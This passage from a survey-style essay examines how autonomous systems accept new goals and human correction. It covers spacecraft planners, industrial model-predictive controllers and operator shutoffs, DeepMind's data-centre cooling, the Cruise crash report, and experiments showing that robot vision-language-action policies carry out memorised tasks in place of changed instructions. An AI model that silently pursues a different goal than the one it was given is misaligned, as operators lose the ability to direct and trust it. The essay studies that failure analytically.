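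The engineers concentrated their tests on safety, because they could accept missing a photograph but not damaging the satellite. They wrote a separate safety monitor, without reference to either model, that checked the actual commands for violations of the safety rules. Even with only two values for each of 36 settings, there would have been over 68 billion combinations to test, so the team instead tested variations of a typical mission, favouring cases at the edge of the expected range. In six months they simulated more than six years of operation.

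NASA extended the software's authority in steps. In July 2003 the satellite executed plans that CASPER had made on the ground. It made its first autonomous science observation in January 2004 and first responded to its own analysis in April. By 2006 the experiment had become the mission's main way of operating. This was a more demanding test than Remote Agent's few days of operation. But the goals were still mostly requests to photograph particular places, and people had spent months encoding what each request involved.

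### Perseverance schedules without backtracking

The Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021, now carries a planner with a narrower job. The operations team writes a file of activities and sends it to the rover, and the planner decides when each will run (JPL, 2022). The file marks each activity as mandatory or optional and lists any others it depends on. Operators also set limits, including a minimum battery charge and the amount of data the rover may add (JPL, 2022). The planner schedules the rover's sleep and the heating that some activities need.

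Fixing a rover's schedule on Earth wastes time, because people have to allow for the longest each activity is likely to take. If a drive ends 40 minutes early, a rover with a fixed schedule waits, whereas Perseverance's planner can bring the next activity forward. The events that make it compute a new schedule include the start of a plan, the rover waking up, a failed or vetoed activity, and an activity that ends earlier or later than expected by more than a set margin (JPL, 2025).

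Unlike Remote Agent's planner, which could get stuck backtracking, Perseverance's planner never revisits a decision. It takes the activities in a fixed order of priority and either places each one in the plan or leaves it out. This makes it easy to prove that every run terminates, as long as each decision takes a limited time, because the file contains finitely many activities and the planner makes only one decision about each.

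Because the planner does not backtrack, it is incomplete, meaning it can miss a plan that fits every activity. Suppose the rover has three free hours in the morning and one in the afternoon. If the planner places a one-hour activity in the morning, it has no room left for a three-hour activity of lower priority. With backtracking, it could move the short activity to the afternoon and schedule both. The ground team can reduce such losses because it knows the order in which the planner considers activities, a point JPL (2025) also makes in a talk on trusted AI for Mars. An operator who sees that the long activity would be left out can change the order before sending the file.

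JPL began work on the planner in 2016, started testing it in October 2021 and put it into regular use on 5 October 2023. By 25 September 2025 it had logged 384 plans, 656 sols (Martian days) and 10,688 scheduling cycles, or about 28 cycles per plan. These totals measure how much the planner was used but not how well it worked, because they leave out how many optional activities it dropped and how often the ground team had to correct it.

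The record is good evidence that a planner can adjust a schedule on another planet, day after day, when activities run early or late, while staying within battery and data limits. But experts who know the software write every plan file, so two years of operation are weak evidence of how it would handle goals from people who do not. Retargeting is also easier than it sounds, because operators replace one list of familiar activities with another and the planner does not have to work out what a new objective requires. The record also cannot show what keeps the rover from resisting a change of plan, since the planner schedules activities that people have chosen and has little scope to influence those people through a schedule.

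### Routes from a language model

In December 2025, JPL tried a neural network in a different part of the process, route planning. For 28 years, human drivers had planned Mars rovers' routes by studying images of the terrain and choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December (sols 1,707 and 1,709 of the mission), generative AI analysed high-resolution orbital images instead, according to NASA's release *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* reports that JPL worked with the AI company Anthropic and used its model Claude. Claude identified hazards and proposed waypoints around them.

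Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* reports that JPL first tested the instructions on a full-scale engineering model of Perseverance on Earth. Once the real rover had the waypoints, its own navigation system, not Claude, steered it, processing images along the way. Particle.news' *Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars, NASA Confirms* adds that people reviewed the routes, that engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in a digital copy of the rover, and that the drives covered 210 and 246 metres.

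Claude, a neural network, chose intermediate goals for the rover's existing navigation system. JPL could ask for another destination, edit a waypoint or discard the whole route before sending anything to Mars. The ability to change the goal therefore came as much from the procedure around Claude as from Claude. The simulations, the review and the rover's navigation system helped to keep the drives within safe limits. Claude's part ended once it had proposed a route, so it had no opportunity to resist a correction during the drives on Mars.

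Claude's routes passed these checks and worked on real terrain, which is notable for a general-purpose model, but two successful drives alone cannot rule out even a high failure rate. If each drive had an independent chance p of failing, the chance of two successes would be (1 − p)², which stays above 5% until p reaches about 78%. The tests on Earth give further reason for confidence. However, any failure rate estimated from the drives would apply to Claude together with its reviewers, the simulations and the rover's navigation. To measure Claude's own reliability, JPL would also need to count the routes that people corrected or rejected before transmission to Mars.

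## Predictive control in plants, data centres and road vehicles

Few spacecraft have flown with a planner, but refineries and factories have installed thousands of model-predictive controllers since Shell Oil's engineers first applied the method in 1973. Operators change the controllers' setpoints and limits during ordinary shifts and switch off any they distrust. Industry therefore provides many more cases than spaceflight of people correcting such systems in daily use, although much of the evidence comes from people who sell or maintain the controllers.

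### How MPC became standard

Plants use MPC largely for economic reasons. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) explains that a process is often most profitable when it runs at several of its limits at once. Keeping a temperature steady earns little by itself, but it lets the plant run closer to a limit without crossing it. Suppose a furnace must not exceed 500 degrees. If its temperature varies by up to 10 degrees either side of the setpoint, the setpoint can't be higher than 490. A controller that reduces the variation to 2 degrees allows a setpoint of 498.

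A plant's MPC usually works in the middle of a hierarchy. A plant-wide optimiser calculates the best settings about once a day, and a local one refines them for each unit every hour. The MPC makes a new plan every minute to move the unit towards those settings. It sends setpoints to simple loops that act every second, mostly PID controllers, each of which adjusts one valve to correct the error in one measurement. The MPC's goal may therefore come from another program. In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou give the example of a refinery that shifts its priorities between gasoline and diesel with the season.

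Vendors told Qin and Badgwell of more than 4,600 applications of predictive control up to 1999, over twice as many as in a survey five years earlier. Of the applications whose industry was known, 67% were in oil refining. The largest, at an olefins plant, had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. These totals are a rough guide, because each vendor decided what to count as one application, which could be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller used in thousands of cars. Qin and Badgwell left out systems that companies had built for themselves, invited only vendors with documented successes, and did not establish how many of the controllers were still running.

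Engineers rate MPC highly. In March 2018 the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the 77 members of its industry committee about the practical impact of control methods, and 66 replied. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that 62% rated the current impact of MPC as high, compared with 91% for PID control and 18% for adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself as the plant changes. MPC ranked first for future impact, which 85% expected to be high. *IFAC Industry Committee* (Samad, 2018) adds that 11% thought MPC had had little or no impact so far. The committee promotes links between industry and control research, and about half its members worked in universities. Of the 66 respondents, 34 had experience in the process industries, where MPC began. The survey's ratings are informed opinions about importance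 and do not measure how well the controllers work.

Companies are still extending the use of predictive control. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* reports that ExxonMobil recently installed a predictive controller with adaptive functions to optimise production at 100 oil wells in the Permian Basin.

### Correcting a controller during a shift

Boder, a consultant with 39 years' experience, writes in *Switching off* that most plants let operators change the controller's limits, both on the quantities it controls and on the valves or setpoints it moves, and remove non-critical variables from its task. A few sites lock most of the limits, so that operators can only switch the controller on or off and change a few essential settings.

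If an operator removes a valve from the controller's task, the controller computes a new plan at the next step to reach the same goal with the remaining valves. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warned in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015) that a large controller may then make moves that nobody expected. The moves may be correct, but they still aim for the same target, even if the operator wanted the unit to run more gently. To change the target, the operator has to alter the setpoint or the limits on the result.

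Sometimes no plan satisfies every limit. Suppose a distillation column has limits on pressure, product impurity and energy use, in that order of priority, and its cooling weakens on a hot day. Some commercial controllers would drop the energy limit first, then the impurity limit if necessary, but keep the pressure limit. Engineers developed such rankings because controllers that rely only on soft constraints, which penalise violations rather than forbid them, tend to break every limit a little. Unlike a fixed penalty, a ranking also holds when a new goal makes crossing a limit more attractive. All the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed treat limits on the valves themselves as hard constraints.

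Two leading control products in the 2003 survey switched themselves off immediately if a critical measurement failed. One of them also shut off with a warning if it could not find a way to bring a quantity such as a tank level to rest. When a less important sensor failed, both products replaced the measurement with the model's prediction and kept running without any feedback on that quantity. Most products detected only complete sensor failures, so they could keep acting on wrong readings indefinitely if a sensor drifted within its normal range.

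When an MPC stops, the PID loops below it keep running, and engineers can program a separate fallback scheme for them, as Darby and colleagues note. Stopping the MPC therefore doesn't stop the plant and doesn't depend on what the MPC does. If the process itself becomes dangerous, an independent safety layer can shut it down.

The fallback also relies on operators' skills, which fade. Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* quotes a warning that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move a valve by hand. It adds that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, when operators most need that skill. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about two operators of the same type of unit. When a cooling fan's belt broke, one foresaw that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the controller's model to hold the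 feed steady during the repair and restored normal operation within 20 minutes. The other operator could explain a feed cut only by saying that the controller had made it.

### Why operators switch it off

Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine in which steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target, and the second steam supply reaches its limit. Two separate PID loops would return the first reading to its setpoint and leave the second off target. The MPC instead lets the first reading fall below its setpoint because this brings the second closer to its own. The compromise is sensible, but an operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted and turn it off, sometimes for the rest of the shift.

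Boder lists other reasons why operators may not use a controller. The engineers may have left out a limit that matters to the operators, a new operator may have missed the training, or an operator may prefer to run the unit by hand. Operators also tend to switch off a large controller entirely when only one part is giving trouble. Forbes and colleagues report that operators at Saudi Aramco, which has over 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, use the controllers more where they have had basic training and talk regularly with the engineers.

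Switching off a controller that is working correctly costs the plant money, but the habit is reasonable for an operator responsible for safety. Discussing newer software, AI advisers that recommend actions to operators, Dow engineer Brian Ashcraft told Chemical Processing that if people can't explain what they see, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". AspenTech designed one such adviser to answer questions about its predictive controller by running simulations, because a language model on its own might invent a plausible explanation. Dow tried it on a couple of controllers, and its specialists felt that it added little to what their existing monitoring tools showed.

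The available figures on how often controllers are switched off are old and second-hand. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a survey reported by Shell in which advanced controllers ran 86% of the time on average (about 51 days off a year), and a study of ethylene plants that found 77% (about 84 days off). These figures do not separate time off for planned maintenance from time off due to distrust of the controller.

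A controller can also be on and do almost nothing. Boder investigated a refinery optimiser that staff had left switched off for a long time, and found that operators had gradually tightened so many limits that the controllers beneath it could make almost no adjustments. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. Operators can correct a controller this way without switching it off, so an uptime figure would miss the change. Dhaliwal, in *Making APC Work*, likewise advises managers not to judge controllers by uptime alone.

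### How a controller decays

An MPC's model describes the plant as it was during the engineers' tests. Afterwards, heat exchangers get dirty, valves begin to stick, and the feed or the production rate changes. The controller then reacts too strongly or weakly, or too early or late. An optimiser can make matters worse by exploiting errors in the model. Darby and colleagues warn that if nobody corrects such problems, staff may switch the controller off permanently. They also found that some companies were consistently good at MPC and others were not.

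Repairing the model is expensive because engineers have to disturb a working plant to see how it responds. Testing and modelling often take more than half the time of an MPC project. Newer software can run the tests while the controller stays on. At one Saudi Aramco refinery, the software moved seven inputs at once and finished in about four days, much faster than the original test. Engineers still had to check the new models before using them. The experts who had installed a controller had often moved to other projects by the time it needed repair. In a 2010 survey of Japanese MPC users, which Forbes and colleagues cite, 33% called dealing with deterioration a major problem.

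A change of goal can also make a controller perform badly. Oil & Gas Journal describes a plant that sells everything it can make, so its MPC maximises output. When demand falls, managers want the lowest operating costs instead. The goal is easy to change, but the plant now runs at a lower rate, where the old model may be wrong. Different limits become active, and different valves reach the end of their range. The engineers probably never tested the controller under this combination of conditions, so they may have to retune or even redesign it.

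The theorems about changing setpoints do not remove this problem, because they assume an accurate model or a known bound on its error. Industry has also used little of the theory. Qin and Badgwell reported in 2003 that no available product made full use of the methods that guarantee stability, and that most academic results on robust MPC would fail for something as simple as a setpoint change. Forbes and colleagues reported that by 2015 almost every package estimated the uncertainty in its models, but the controllers still made no explicit use of these estimates. Industry's decades of experience are therefore mostly with controllers that engineers tuned and tested by simulation, and provide little evidence about designs that come with guarantees.

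The record shows that operators can routinely give an optimising controller a new goal, and that it pursues that goal well near the conditions in which engineers tested it. The record is less informative about whether the controller would keep within limits by itself, because operators, PID loops and safety systems also enforce them. Nor does it show much about whether a controller would resist being switched off, because plant controllers cannot reach their off switches.

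Reports of MPC's successes and failures both come from interested parties. Vendors supply the installation counts. Oil & Gas Journal reports that 25% of applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years, for lack of support and monitoring, but the article introduces a case study of monitoring software. *Advanced Process Control failure in Mineral Processing*, published by the process-control company Mipac, cites McKinsey for the claim that some industrial companies have under 10% of their controllers active or properly optimised. These figures are hard to reconcile with average uptimes of 77% and 86%, unless the uptime surveys left out controllers that plants had abandoned. Samad and colleagues note that companies often keep even their successes quiet, because of confidentiality or because they gain nothing by publishing. They have even less reason to report that a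 controller made a bad move before an operator caught it.

### Cooling Google's data centres

Google has used MPC with a model fitted automatically to data. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that controlled the fans and water valves cooling a large server floor. The program first varied the fan speeds and valve openings at random, within safe limits, and recorded the effect on temperature and air pressure. After a few hours it had enough data to fit a linear model. It then worked like any other MPC and cooled the floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers while keeping conditions safe.

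The setpoints for temperature and pressure were part of the cost function, not the fitted model, so staff could change them without collecting new data. But a linear model fitted to a few hours of cautious exploration is reliable only near the conditions it covered, and those hours could not include every season or a rare equipment failure.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain or that violated the safety constraints, and chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checked the action before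 carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

Energy savings from DeepMind's system rose from about 12% to about 30% in nine months as it gathered data. DeepMind had confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial facilities where a later system used reinforcement learning to control cooling.

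DeepMind's 2018 system replaced the hand-written model with neural networks but still chose explicitly among predicted outcomes, and it kept an independent check and a simple fallback. This is encouraging evidence that a learned part can fit into the older arrangement. Judging the learned part alone would require knowing how often the local controls rejected an action or had to take over, which the energy savings do not show.

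### The Cruise accident

A controller's errors are harder to correct in a road vehicle than in a refinery. Engineers tailor a refinery's controller to one unit and can adjust it on site, as Samad and colleagues point out, while a carmaker may install the same controller in hundreds of thousands of vehicles and need a recall to change it. A driverless car also has no operator at a panel who can take over within a second.

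On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The companies' boards commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024), the taxi braked, hit the woman at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour before the taxi stopped again. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software failed to keep track of her. She survived with serious injuries.

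Like an MPC controller, a self-driving car repeatedly plans a short stretch of movement and revises the plan as new measurements arrive. But the taxi's harmful pull-over was a programmed response triggered by how its software classified the collision, not the choice of an optimiser comparing possible paths. Pulling over is normally a safety measure, but here the car should have stayed still. An MPC controller could have done the same harm if given the kerb as its setpoint and a description of the scene with nobody under the car, because every guarantee about MPC assumes that the plan starts from the true state, or close to it. The accident is therefore poor evidence against optimisation as such, but it shows how a system can competently pursue a goal that a mistaken perception has made dangerous.

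Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after such a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar accident with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testing would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare unless engineers thought of the scenario in advance.

The public also learned of the dragging late. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise staff intended to rely on a video of the accident to inform officials and did not point out the dragging, and the company's written report to the federal road-safety regulator omitted it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise was legally required to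 report this crash, but a refinery generally does not have to report that an operator switched off an MPC after a bad move, so outsiders are unlikely to hear of it unless it leads to an accident.

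## Robot policies trained to follow a stated goal

Unlike a planner or a model-predictive controller, a goal-conditioned policy does not run a search when an operator changes its goal, so a new goal changes the robot's behaviour only if training made its actions depend on the goal in the right way. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested this by moving objects and rewriting instructions. Robots that succeeded at more than 90% of their usual tasks often ignored a new instruction and smoothly carried out a familiar task instead.

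### Learning from attempts and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. When the policy takes a goal, the network commonly learns a value function Q(s, a, g). It estimates the total future reward if the robot takes action a in situation s and then does as well as it can towards goal g. Suppose every step costs 1 and an attempt ends when the robot reaches its goal. If a leads straight to g, then Q(s, a, g) = −1. Otherwise

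Q(s, a, g) = −1 + max Q(s′, a′, g),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the next action a′. The robot takes the action with the highest value for its current goal.

Early in training the robot rarely reaches the goal, so it has few successes to learn from. For example, a robot on a track with positions 0 to 5 is told to go from 0 to 5. It moves right three times, runs out of time and stops at 3. As an attempt to reach 5, this record contains only penalties. The training program can also store the attempt with the goal changed to 3, which makes it a success. The last move now gives Q(2, right, 3) = −1, the move before it gives Q(1, right, 3) = −2, and the first gives Q(0, right, 3) = −3. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. It turns attempts that failed at their original goal into examples of reaching many other goals.

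Relabelling alone does not ensure that the policy learns to use the goal. A robot at position 2 must move right to reach position 3 and left to reach position 1. If the records contain successful examples of both, a rule must depend on the goal to fit them. But if the robot has only ever moved right, the rule "always move right" fits every record, and a robot following that rule will go the wrong way when sent to position 1.

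Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mainly by imitation. People guide a robot through each task many times, and the recordings pair camera images s and a written instruction ℓ with the demonstrated movement a. Two of the models in the experiments below, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T-N1.7 from Nvidia, learn to imitate by flow matching. The training program blends the movement with random noise a₀ to get

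aₜ = (1 − t)·a₀ + t·a, with t between 0 and 1,

and trains the network to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the movement. In use, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it arrives at a movement. The training error depends only on how well the network reproduces the demonstrations, and not on whether it used the instruction to do so.

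Return-conditioned models take a desired total reward as their goal input. Developers train them on recorded attempts, each labelled with the reward it earned. Users then request a high reward, but if it exceeds every reward in the records, the training data contains no example of how to earn it.

### Three rules that fit the same demonstrations

Suppose that every demonstration of "pick up the soup" takes place on a table with the soup on the left and the butter on the right. Every demonstration of "pick up the butter" takes place on another table, with the butter at the front. A network could fit all of them by recognising the table and repeating the movement that belongs to it. It could also recognise the instruction and repeat the movement that belongs to that, or find the named object in the image and reach for it. These rules come apart only when someone changes the soup table or the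 request:

| Rule | Butter requested at the soup table | Soup and butter swapped, soup requested |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the scene | Left, to the soup | Left, to the butter |
| Look up the instruction | Front, where the butter used to be | Left, to the butter |
| Find the named object | Right, to the butter | Right, to the soup |

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows why training need not favour the rule that finds the object. The paper writes an idealised instruction lookup as π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the demonstrated instruction most similar to the given instruction ℓ. In flow matching, the best possible prediction is the average of a − a₀ given everything the network receives. If k(ℓ) almost determines the demonstrated movement, this average barely changes when k(ℓ) replaces the full image and instruction. The lookup then has nearly as low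 an error as a policy that finds the object. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, where several solutions fit the training data but behave differently elsewhere.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, make the corresponding argument about scenes. Operators usually record one task many times in one setting, so a picture of a cabinet almost always comes with the instruction to open it. Let I(ℓ; a | v) be the information that the instruction and the action share once the image v is known. It satisfies

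I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If the image always identifies the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and the instruction can add nothing that helps predict the demonstrated action.

Both arguments establish that a lookup is sufficient for the training data. Which rule a particular network has learned is a question for experiments.

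### Moved targets and blank instructions

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises the standard test for repeating the training tasks with barely visible shifts in the starting positions. The paper introduces a version that changes the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks or the surroundings, and uses it to test the VLAs OpenVLA, π0 and π0's successor, π0.5.

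In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the instruction is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made almost the same movement. These examples come from a single task and don't include failure rates. Zhou and colleagues also measured success as they moved the target. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units. They concluded that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised movements.

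In the same month, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against seven kinds of change. A new camera angle or a new starting pose for the arm did the most damage. Rewording the instruction reduced success by about 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop. Fei and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether this was because the models understood language well, and concluded that VLAs tend to ignore instructions completely. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on the Object suite, although it fell substantially on long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object.

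### The instruction that never arrived

Some published LIBERO-PRO scores may be invalid because of a fault in the benchmark's released code. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the benchmark wrote each changed instruction into a task file, but the evaluation program read the instruction from the file's name, which still had the old wording. The policy therefore received the old instruction, while the scoring program checked for the new task. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the fault.

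Under this code, a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would fail nearly every changed task, so failures on those tasks are not evidence that a model ignored its instructions. Good scores on reworded instructions are also uninformative, because the policy never received the rewording. The results for moved objects still stand, since those tests keep the original instruction. If Zhou and colleagues obtained their scores with the released code, their results for changed tasks and reworded instructions have to be set aside, as do those of any later paper that used the code without the correction. The appendix describes the fault only in LIBERO-PRO, so it gives no reason to doubt the LIBERO-Plus results.

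Chen and colleagues corrected the delivery and ran π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 again, with 500 attempts for each suite and type of change. π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts on the ordinary tasks. When the instruction asked for a different task, it succeeded in 53% of attempts on the Spatial suite, 21% on Goal, 17% on Long and 11% on Object. GR00T-N1.7 scored 51%, 10%, 10% and 9% on the same suites, in that order. The changed tasks were feasible, because a simple script given every object's exact position completed 90 of 100 on the Object suite. The weakness reported in the earlier papers is therefore real, but these models do not fail completely.

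### Success without any language

Lian and colleagues measured how much a policy needs its instructions by training one model in the normal way and another with every instruction masked. On 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulator of household work, the model without language succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the model with language in 47.8%. On LIBERO the results depended on the suite:

| LIBERO suite | Trained without language | Trained with language |
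|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Goal suite, all ten tasks use the same arrangement of objects, so the image doesn't show whether to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The model without language succeeded about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks. In the other suites, the scene generally identifies the task.

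This experiment shows that the tests hardly require language, but the model trained with language may still have used it. To find out whether and how a trained policy uses its instruction, researchers have to change the instruction and watch where the arm goes.

### What the arm does instead

Chen and colleagues made 381 targeted changes to scenes and instructions, ran π0.5 on each, and had a person compare every video with the requested task, the original task and the other demonstrated tasks. The arm repeated familiar behaviour in 69% of the attempts, carrying out the original task in 200 cases, another task from the training data in 59, and a combination of pieces of familiar tasks in 5. It did what the change required, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved without any coherent pattern in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the first in 91% of them on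 whether the behaviour was familiar or correct. GR00T-N1.7 repeated familiar behaviour in 73% of the same tests and met the new requirement in 14%.

The overall percentages depend on which changes the researchers included. The familiar behaviour could still be correct after two types of change, a 10-centimetre shift of the target and a reworded description of its location. Excluding these raises the share of attempts that showed the familiar behaviour to 87% of 291.

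Individual tests are more informative than the total. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction in the Goal suite at once, the arm carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 attempts. The scene was the same, so the instruction clearly had an effect, but it led to the wrong movement. When they changed the destination in an instruction in the Spatial suite, the arm still took the bowl to the old one in all 30 attempts.

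Another test separated the choice of target from the movement towards it. The researchers kept the instruction the same, swapped the named object with another one, and shifted the replacement by 10 centimetres. In all nine attempts the arm went to the replacement in its shifted position. The arm was using the camera to steer its approach rather than replaying fixed coordinates, but it had selected its target by where the named object usually was, not by name.

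An operator who watched only how well the arm moved would miss most of these failures, because the policies competently did something other than what was asked and gave no sign of a problem. These failures were not resistance, since the policies had no way to interfere with a change of goal in these tests and no reason to. The tests also set the goal before the arm began to move, so they do not show what happens when an operator changes an instruction halfway through a task.

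### Do policies ignore instructions or retrieve a movement?

Fei and colleagues reported that instructions have almost no effect, while Chen and colleagues found that each instruction selects a memorised movement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested these explanations against each other. In five scenes from the Object suite, they requested a different object, using an instruction the model had learned in another scene, and recorded where the gripper first closed. As in the example of the soup and the butter, it could close where the scene's original task would send it, where the requested object had stood in training, or on the requested object itself.

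| Model | Attempts | Place of the scene's original task | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The answer therefore depends on the model. For OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, the scene almost always determined the movement, even when the instruction changed. For π0 and its two relatives, the instruction usually determined the movement, but it led the arm to a remembered place rather than to the object. Fei and colleagues ran their blank-instruction test on OpenVLA-OFT, and Chen and colleagues studied π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Each group described its own models correctly, but neither description holds for VLAs in general.

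Whether a policy uses its instruction also depends on the training tasks. OpenVLA-OFT averages 96.8% across the four LIBERO suites. Even with perfect scores on the other three, it would need at least 87% on Goal to reach that average, and a policy that ignored instructions could not do much better than 10% there. The same design therefore uses the instruction when the scene doesn't identify the task, but can work without it when the scene does. The training data are not the only factor, since π0 learned to rely on instructions in the Object suite even though the scenes were enough to identify the task. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the reason, which could lie in the architecture or in earlier training.

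Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, trained a small VLA on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the matching image, it moved in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% without an image, and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, below the 50% expected from chance. The instruction was the same throughout, so the misleading image must have biased the model toward the opposite direction.

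Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for moments sampled from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and measured the effect inside π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". They reacted comparatively little to more abstract wording or to the name of an object that was not in the scene. This suggests that instructions affect the two models unevenly. The measurements compare predictions with the original demonstration, so they show where language has an influence, but not whether the robot would have acted correctly.

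Zhang and colleagues' results are also a check on the corrected LIBERO-PRO scores. When they changed the instructions, π0.5 succeeded 55% of the time on Spatial, 23% on Goal and 11% on Object. Each rate is within about two percentage points of what Chen and colleagues found after fixing the delivery.

### Redirecting the arm from inside

If an instruction selects a movement, that selection should be visible in the network's internal state. Chen and colleagues examined 45 attempts in which a changed Goal instruction had led π0.5 to carry out another demonstrated task. They compared the internal state in each attempt with the states that the ten training instructions produced in the same scene. In 34 attempts, the closest match came from the instruction for the task that the arm carried out. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22.

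A match of this kind is a correlation, so they also intervened. Each time the policy computed a movement for one task from the Object suite, they replaced the internal state that feeds the action-producing part of the network with the state from the beginning of another task. The arm ended up closer to the other task's object than to the original task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. GR00T-N1.7 gave a similar result, with 121 such attempts with the replacement and none without it. Both models completed the original task every time without the replacement and never with it.

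Replacing the state does steer the arm, but neither model ever completed the other task, so an engineer could not rely on this method to change the goal. The replacement was a frozen state from the other task's first moment, so the state no longer gave the network current information about the scene. It also contained that task's image as well as its instruction, so language alone may not explain the change of direction. The replacement shifted π0.5's arm towards the new object in all 50 pairs of tasks, but in 21 of them the arm never ended up nearer to that object than to the original one in four attempts.

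Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which π0.5 loses track of a moved object. They measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another. After they moved an object, π0.5's attention from the object's name to its new place was about six times the average for the image. In π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, attention to the new place stayed near the average. So π0.5 could usually connect the name to the right part of the image, but the arm mostly went to the old place.

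In π0.5, an instruction can affect the movement along two routes. The part of the network that produces actions can read the instruction directly, or it can read image data that have already absorbed the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn, in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another:

- With both routes open, the gripper first closed on the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts.
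- With the route through the image blocked, it never did.
- With the direct route blocked, it did so in 64 attempts.

The route through the image therefore guides the arm to the object, while the direct route tends to send it back to the remembered place. This conflict isn't noticeable in the original scenes, because both routes lead to the same spot. In those scenes, the gripper still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked. The two routes are not perfectly separated, because the instruction data on the direct route also contain some information from the image.

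### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a correction that needs no further training. At each step of flow matching, the network predicts a direction v for the movement. Their method, pathway-separated guidance, computes two more predictions, each with one route masked. The difference between v and the prediction without the image route gives that route's contribution, v_g, and the same subtraction for the direct route gives v_d. The arm then follows

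v + 5·v_g − v_d,

which amplifies the influence of the object's location and removes that of the remembered place.

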